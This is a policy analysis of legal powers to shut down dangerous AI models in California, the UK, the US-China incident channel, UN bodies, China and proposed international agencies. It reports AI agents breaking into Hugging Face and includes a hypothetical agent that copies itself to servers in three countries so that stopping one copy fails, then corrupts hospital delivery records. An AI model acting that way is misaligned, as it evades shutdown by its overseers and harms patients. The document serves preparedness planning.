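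UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the proposal's main power would let state officials order a model to stop immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The developer would have to obey at once but could ask a court for a temporary injunction. After every order, the emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

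These recommendations answer several of the objections to the federal bill. Officials could act on an imminent threat without waiting for damage. The rule on restrictive measures is close to the one in the Siracusa Principles and could spare a hospital a full shutdown. The duty to lift the order is also welcome, but officials who decide for themselves when the danger has passed may be slow to lift it, so the order would still need a fixed end date.

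If legislators adopt the word "compelling", that strict standard might stop officials from acting in the first hours of an emergency on a credible warning that later proves right. It would suit the extension of an order better than a short first order.

Independent auditors could supply the evidence. Under the proposals, licensed organisations would assess models throughout their development and give regulators their unredacted findings. In an emergency, the state would not have to rely on the company alone for information, which would help to meet Cato's demand for independent findings without days of delay. The auditors' independence is less certain. Rif Saurous, who works for the AI evaluator METR, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic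 releases*. The report therefore suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

California's proposal would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. These changes would have been more useful in July than the shutdown power, which is meant for companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system.

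The federal government could try to block a California shutdown order. In February the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models, and it is unclear what a company should do if California ordered it to stop a model that the federal government wanted to keep running. Valid federal law overrides state law, so California would probably lose. A California order would also affect people far beyond the state. According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, and their customers are everywhere. Customers outside the state can't vote for the officials who would sign the order, which makes a right for users to seek exemptions more important.

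Politics will influence the proposals too. CalMatters describes Newsom as widely expected to run for president, and in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) he accused Donald Trump of leaving regulation to the companies. Cato worries that public alarm will make emergency powers seem normal before there is an emergency. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Such alarm could push a governor to act on weak evidence, but it is also a reason to settle the limits on these powers now, as Cato recommends.

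The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature passes them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation but was noncommittal about the shutdown power in its published response.

### The British amendment

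The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for emergency powers over AI in September 2025. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker quotes the centre's conclusion that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The centre wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It also wanted companies to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

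Its conclusion may be too strong, because the Civil Contingencies Act would probably let ministers close a data centre in a grave emergency. But the Act does not require anyone to install an off switch or practise using it beforehand.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to fill this gap with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the computer systems behind essential services. Eleven other MPs, including Conservatives, and the campaign group ControlAI supported the amendment, NC12. The House of Commons considered it with other amendments on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

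As drafted, the clause in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that it makes available. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" covers large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act on the compromise before it led to a catastrophe. This is a better trigger than any of the four in the American bill.

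The time limits are weaker. The minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would get a vote, and the shutdown could continue indefinitely. Sobel's clause could easily have included the Civil Contingencies Act's rule that regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them.

The right to go to court also does not clearly cover the original shutdown order. In Sobel's text, it applies when the government steps in to enforce the rules, for example by closing premises because it believes that an operator is breaking them. The High Court could then cancel or change the government's requirements and order compensation, which no other proposal here offers. An operator that obeyed the original order might have to rely on ordinary judicial review, under which compensation is much harder to get. Only the operator or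 provider would be told of a right to go to court, so a hospital or a business that used the data centre would gain nothing from this part of the clause.

Hospitals have particular reason to worry about a power over whole data centres. One building may hold patient records and payment systems next to the AI model that caused the problem. The clause allows the minister to shut down only the AI system, but does not require the minister to try that first. It also requires an inquiry and repairs before the data centre may reopen. That makes sense for a dangerous model, but it could keep unrelated services offline after the danger has passed.

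Unlike the American bill, NC12 would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises and keep a secure channel open to the minister. An exercise could reveal that an off switch does not work, or that a hospital has no backup, while there is still time to fix it.

Like the American bill, the clause might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It applies to AI systems that are available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, and agents in a company's internal test are available to neither. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. But as drafted, the power would probably not help until the developer had released the system.

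### The House of Lords and the government's alternative

The government had not endorsed NC12, and in September Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords. He proposed powers to shut down both AI systems and data centres, and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from other peers meant to find out whether the bill's definition of digital services covered AI models at all. The government rejected Lord Birt's call for a single regulator for cyber resilience.

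Ministers preferred to extend their own powers in other ways. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in August they proposed measures that could stop essential services from buying from risky suppliers. On 19 October they tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

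Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as granting broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. A company could be covered simply because a British energy supplier used its model. The amendment does not appear to include a power to shut down a model.

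Inspection could produce the evidence that an emergency order needs, so the government's approach has some merit as a first step. But if an inspection found an urgent danger and the company disagreed, ministers would still have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act. Smith mainly objects to how little scrutiny the clause would receive. The government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and the debate due on Monday 26 October was likely to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. Parliament would also approve the power before seeing most of the rules.

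Secrecy is also a problem in another part of the bill, which lets ministers give national security directions. In February a minister told a committee that some part of Parliament could scrutinise these directions even if they were redacted. An MP later complained in Hansard that a follow-up letter had made a slightly different promise, to lay copies before Parliament with an exception for national security. If a direction affected an AI model, legislators might not see the order they were supposed to check. At a minimum, a committee with security clearance should receive every direction in full.

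### Copies and foreign systems

An order to the developer may not end the danger if other people hold copies of the model's weights. The American bill applies only to companies that offer a model as a service and earn a lot from it, so it would not cover a thief, a hobbyist or a small hosting firm. The department may, however, consider how developers release their weights when it revises the definitions.

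Sobel's clause would do somewhat better because a minister could order a data centre to act, whoever had developed the model running there. A similar power over American data centres would improve Lieu's bill. The most capable models need a lot of expensive hardware, so keeping a dangerous model out of large data centres would greatly reduce what its users could do with it, even if some copies survived. This might have almost no benefit against a system that could spread by itself and do serious damage from a few machines.

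Thierer makes the same point about foreign systems, noting that American law does not govern Chinese ones. This is a good reason not to rely on a national shutdown law alone, but a weak reason not to have one, since several of the leading developers are American. The problem is greater for Britain. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch "only solves half the problem", because reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost sells a British alternative, but the June order supports his argument, since it cut off British users of two American models overnight without any British official having a say. A British minister who closed a British data centre to a dangerous model would also still have to ask the American government to stop the copies running in Virginia.

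## International arrangements for an AI emergency

No government can lawfully order a shutdown in another country, and no international arrangement made for AI gives anyone that power. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and the UN Secretary-General can call governments together in a crisis, but neither arrangement compels anyone to act. The Security Council could order states to suspend a system, though any permanent member could veto the order. Bodies with stronger powers have only been proposed, and the proposals are vague about voting and give little attention to people who would lose a service. For now, a joint shutdown would depend on several governments using their own laws at about the same time, and on cloud companies agreeing to act before being forced to.

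### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China had tried to talk about AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

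Talks resumed in September 2026, this time as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

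Neither announcement explained how the channel would work. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it, which incidents to report or what either side should do after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Hugging Face break-in shows how this might happen, because OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. If the target had been a Chinese platform, investigators in Beijing could have spent those four days unsure whether an American company had attacked it on purpose.

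A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told the US broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States has no such general federal rule. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but those reports go to the state, which has no part in the channel.

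Experts disagree about what would trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face break-in from the start, but it could also produce so many minor alerts that officials learn to ignore them. Chan's trigger might produce a warning only after the hospital had shut down. The two triggers could be combined if technical staff exchanged routine notices about intrusions and referred only grave cases to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants an incident that affects nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

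Researchers have only begun to turn such ideas into usable rules. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They propose a common set that governments could use while choosing their own measures. In a summary of this work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado explain that the criteria should identify incidents that one country cannot contain alone and also cover patterns of smaller incidents. They add that the designers of a trigger must check who will hold the relevant data at each stage. A government cannot use a trigger based on a company's private logs if it has no access to them.

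Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced one result, an agreement between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that chooses its own targets.

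In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have announced a start date for the channel or named the officials who would answer it.

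Tying the channel to trade talks is risky. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind. An incident channel is most valuable during such a dispute, when each side is quicker to suspect the other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing mechanism drawing on the two countries' consultations on military safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

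*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* likewise recommends a narrow, voluntary channel that the two sides would use routinely and that would commit neither to any action. The case for this design is that neither government would accept more, and that a channel with no power to compel needs few safeguards. But a government embarrassed by an incident can keep quiet. By contrast, a 1986 convention requires a state to notify others immediately of a nuclear accident whose radiation could affect them. A similar duty for AI seems a realistic next step, since it would not require anyone to switch anything off.

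A two-country channel also leaves out everyone else. Australia is not part of the arrangement, although one of the known incidents of 2026 involved an OpenAI agent in an Australian government health portal. The two governments have not promised to tell the public about warnings either. Some secrecy is reasonable because a warning may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. That would justify delaying publication of a warning until engineers have fixed the weakness, but not withholding it permanently.

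### The UN's emergency platforms

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments for standing authority to convene an "emergency platform" automatically in a major global crisis. A platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others who could help. Governments granted him less in the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. They asked him to develop protocols for convening platforms in consultation with them, including criteria for starting and ending each one. A platform may last only for a limited period and may not become a permanent body. It must respect national sovereignty and not interfere with the Security Council's powers.

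The Pact reserves platforms for "complex global shocks", which severely disrupt a significant proportion of countries and several sectors at once. A worldwide failure of AI systems that banks and hospitals share would probably qualify, but a dangerous system in three countries might not, even if it was about to spread.

The Secretary-General could use a platform to ask governments for pledges and to direct aid to countries that had lost essential services. He could not order a company to hand over logs or a state to close a data centre. The same Pact led to an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on its governance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The panel might help governments agree on what had gone wrong, but it has no emergency powers either. Small states gain the most from the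 UN's role, because a platform can include countries that neither the United States nor China would think to consult.

### How China plans for AI emergencies

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a danger that needs wide monitoring and prevention. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding.

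A national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in a guide issued in September 2025. The guide sorts security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, prepare for emergencies and review their own response afterwards.

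China already has a scale of severity that the incident channel could use. If American officials agreed on which of their own incidents matched China's most serious level, the two sides would have at least a rough trigger. China can also enforce its decisions at home. Companies must register public-facing models that could influence opinion, and must pass a security assessment before release. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service.

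The system is less prepared for a catastrophe than the plan suggests. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent a disaster during a model's development remain underdeveloped. Some voluntary work goes further. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" beyond which a developer may have to restrict further development or release. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves, but it has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures for each dangerous ability.

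Safeguards for civilians are a bigger concern. To pass the assessment, a model must uphold "core socialist values", so the officials who look for dangerous systems also police political speech. A government that treats a forbidden opinion as a security incident could ask foreign companies to help suppress it. Any joint trigger should therefore cover only physical, economic and technical harm, not the content categories.

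### Proposals for a stronger body

One idea is to copy the WHO's Emergency Committee. A researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, with contributions from Alibaba and Tencent. The report uses the WHO's rules as a model for sharing warnings and intervening quickly when a danger spreads across borders. The most ambitious version of this idea would let a multinational committee suspend the deployment of a dangerous AI system.

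The WHO Director-General alone can declare a health emergency because the declaration binds nobody. A binding suspension would need a vote, and nobody seems to have settled how that vote should work. If every member had to agree, the developer's home government could veto the suspension to protect its company, much as a permanent member can veto a Security Council resolution. If a majority was enough, the committee could order a suspension that the states hosting the data centres refused to carry out. Most of the leading developers are in two countries, so such a refusal might make the order ineffective.

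A possible compromise is for the committee to vote only on the facts. Members would pass laws in advance allowing each government to suspend the system on its own territory for 72 hours after a finding by, say, two-thirds of the committee. Companies would then receive orders from their own governments, and national courts could review those orders. A government that disagreed with the finding could decline to act, but it would have to do so publicly while others acted. This would not stop a system that its home government wanted to keep running, but it would let the other states protect themselves quickly without each having to investigate from the beginning.

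The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is another popular model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that Guterres supported creating a similar body for AI. It also drafts a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and cites a proposal for an international organisation to police a limit on the computing power developers may use.

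The IAEA's inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted, and report to a board of 35 governments. The board usually decides by simple majority, and no state has a veto. If it finds that a state has broken its commitments, it can report that state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. A state can also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002.

An AI inspectorate could bind companies in the same indirect way. Governments would license large data centres only if they admitted inspectors and kept logs. Large clusters of chips are fairly hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling, but a stolen model is much easier to copy and move than uranium. Inspection would also be too slow to stop a system in its first hours. In an emergency, governments would mainly use it to locate large data centres and confirm that a shutdown had taken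 place. States would worry about inspectors learning their companies' secrets. Civilians would gain only indirectly, unless the treaty also let them apply for exemptions.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Its members would track AI chips and check how they were used, because the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other. Each government would impose the prohibitions on its own companies, and people could keep using existing AI applications that the coalition considered safe. The coalition could do little unless both leading governments agreed, whatever its formal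 voting rule.

The proposed halt is closer to long-term arms control than to an emergency measure. It would last until development could continue without the dangers MIRI fears, a condition that may never clearly be met. If states adopted such an agreement, they would need to publish evidence and vote regularly on whether to continue it.

Enforcement is also unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier research agenda for a halt, leaves open which institution would oversee an agreement and how governments should respond to suspected violations. It suggests starting with cheap monitoring and, if that raises an alarm, using more expensive checks such as sending inspectors or reading logs. These further checks would protect a state from being punished because of a faulty sensor, but the longer they took, the less they would help against a system that was already causing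 harm.

These proposals share the problem of concentrating power. Any government that wanted to cripple a foreign competitor would want control of a body that could switch off AI systems worldwide, and two governments that controlled most of the remaining computing power could dictate terms to everyone else. Supporters can answer that a few companies and two governments already hold much of this power, with less supervision than a treaty would provide. That answer is reasonable, but it is a much stronger argument for a body that can order a brief suspension than for one that can decide who may build AI.

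Smaller states also complain that they could lose services on the vote of governments that never consulted them, and few have developers of their own to switch to. The best argument for a small group is that it can act faster and has fewer competing agendas to settle, which is why *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends two parties. Speed matters less once the first order is in force. A small group could, for example, issue an order lasting 72 hours, and a wider group with elected members from every region could decide whether to extend it and whether to exempt hospitals.

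### What preparedness research has found

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking dangers by likelihood and harm. That works badly for AI, because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. Britain's *National Security Risk Assessment* leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Even a correct ranking can lead to poor plans. Influenza topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

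In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) started instead from what a government must be able to do. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They did this to avoid choosing only the scenarios they already had in mind, as American emergency planners had done when they built a national list of 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

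They then asked, for each capability and scenario, whether the capability applied, whether a government could deploy it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness (E) and its harm to others (X) from 1 to 3. A government can combine the answers in different ways. A cautious one might count only cases where a measure helps without backfiring:

no-regret score = number of scenarios in which the capability applies, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

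Organising the government's own institutions for a crisis and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis by themselves. Under that rule, organising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response. Responses to biological and cyber scenarios could rely more on institutions that governments already have.

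These results are only illustrative, because the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, no more than two people rated each, and the raters belonged to the team that designed the method. The researchers say they hold the ranking lightly. The difference between coordination and containment is still plausible. A meeting of governments is useful in almost any crisis, but it does not stop an AI system unless someone present can reach the servers. The US-China channel and the UN platforms offer some coordination but no containment.

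*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose employees fear that its new model is dangerous but do not know whom in government to tell. This earlier work recommends more modest preparations: a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside the leading companies, written response plans and regular drills. An international drill would be especially useful because it would show, before a real emergency, which country's laws would delay a response the most.

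### One system in three countries

Suppose an American developer's AI agent manages deliveries for ports and hospitals. It copies itself onto servers it has rented from three cloud companies, in Virginia, London and Amsterdam, and one night it starts rewriting delivery records. Each copy causes $5 million of damage an hour. If someone stops one copy, the others take over its work, so the total damage stays at $15 million an hour until all three have stopped.

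In the first hour, a London hospital notices that its medicines are going to the wrong places. The hospital tells Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which can advise but cannot order a shutdown, and nobody in Washington or Amsterdam knows about the problem yet.

In the third hour, the developer traces the fault to its agent and withdraws the agent from its own service. The copies on other companies' servers keep running. The developer calls the three cloud companies, although the reporting rules would allow it to act much more slowly. It has a day to tell California if lives are at immediate risk, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither rule requires it to tell the British government.

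In the fourth hour, the Virginia company suspends the account for breaking its terms of service. It can do this without a legal order, and consent is by far the fastest method available. The London company hesitates because the account seems to belong to a hospital supplier that might sue. The Amsterdam company wants a legal order before it does anything with a customer's data.

If the Virginia company had refused, American officials would have had no simple way to compel it. The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill. Another export control letter could restrict foreigners' use of the agent, but it would not clearly require anyone to stop a copy running in Virginia. The president could try using emergency sanctions powers, arguing that the copies in London and Amsterdam had made the threat substantially foreign. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers or the data on them.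 Virginia's governor might also be able to declare a state emergency, depending on how broadly state law defines one.

By the twelfth hour, a senior British minister has signed regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act that order the London data centre to isolate the copy. The regulations still need Parliament's approval, and they have no force in Virginia or Amsterdam. The minister also depends on the developer's cooperation to get technical details in time to identify the copy.

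Action in Amsterdam takes until the twentieth hour. The European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market without first hearing the developer's case, but the developer has already withdrawn its agent, and the Commission's power does not cover a data centre. The Dutch authorities have to use their own law, most likely an order from a prosecutor with a judge's approval.

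The total damage is 20 × $15 million = $300 million. If all three companies had acted in the fourth hour, it would have been $60 million. Stopping the Virginia copy early saved nothing, because the other two took over its work. When copies can replace one another, every country's loss depends on how long the slowest one takes to act.

International bodies could do little in those twenty hours. The Security Council could bind all three states, but its members would first have to agree on a text. The Secretary-General could invite governments to a meeting. If a copy turned up in China, Washington could contact Beijing through the new channel, provided someone there was available to respond. Police in all three countries belong to a network under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Each member keeps a contact available at all hours, and members can ask one another to preserve evidence. That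 evidence would help investigators afterwards, but the network does not oblige any country to shut down a server.

People harmed by the agent, or by the orders to stop it, would have to complain country by country. A British patient could sue the hospital or the developer, and could ask the data protection regulator to investigate the corrupted records. If the minister's order had cut off the patient's care, the High Court could review it, and the European Court of Human Rights could hear the case once the British courts had finished. None of these routes would be quick enough to restore the service that night.

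A Dutch patient would have similar rights at home. The Netherlands, unlike the United Kingdom and the United States, also lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. If the Commission had restricted the model, however, the patient would struggle to challenge that decision directly in the EU courts, because most applicants must show that a measure affects them individually.

An American patient could sue the companies and might challenge a federal or state order in court, but a court would probably give an export control letter very limited review. A clinic in Kenya that had relied on the Amsterdam data centre could sue in a Dutch court, but probably could not afford to. No court could review the joint response as a whole, because each would review only its own government's part.
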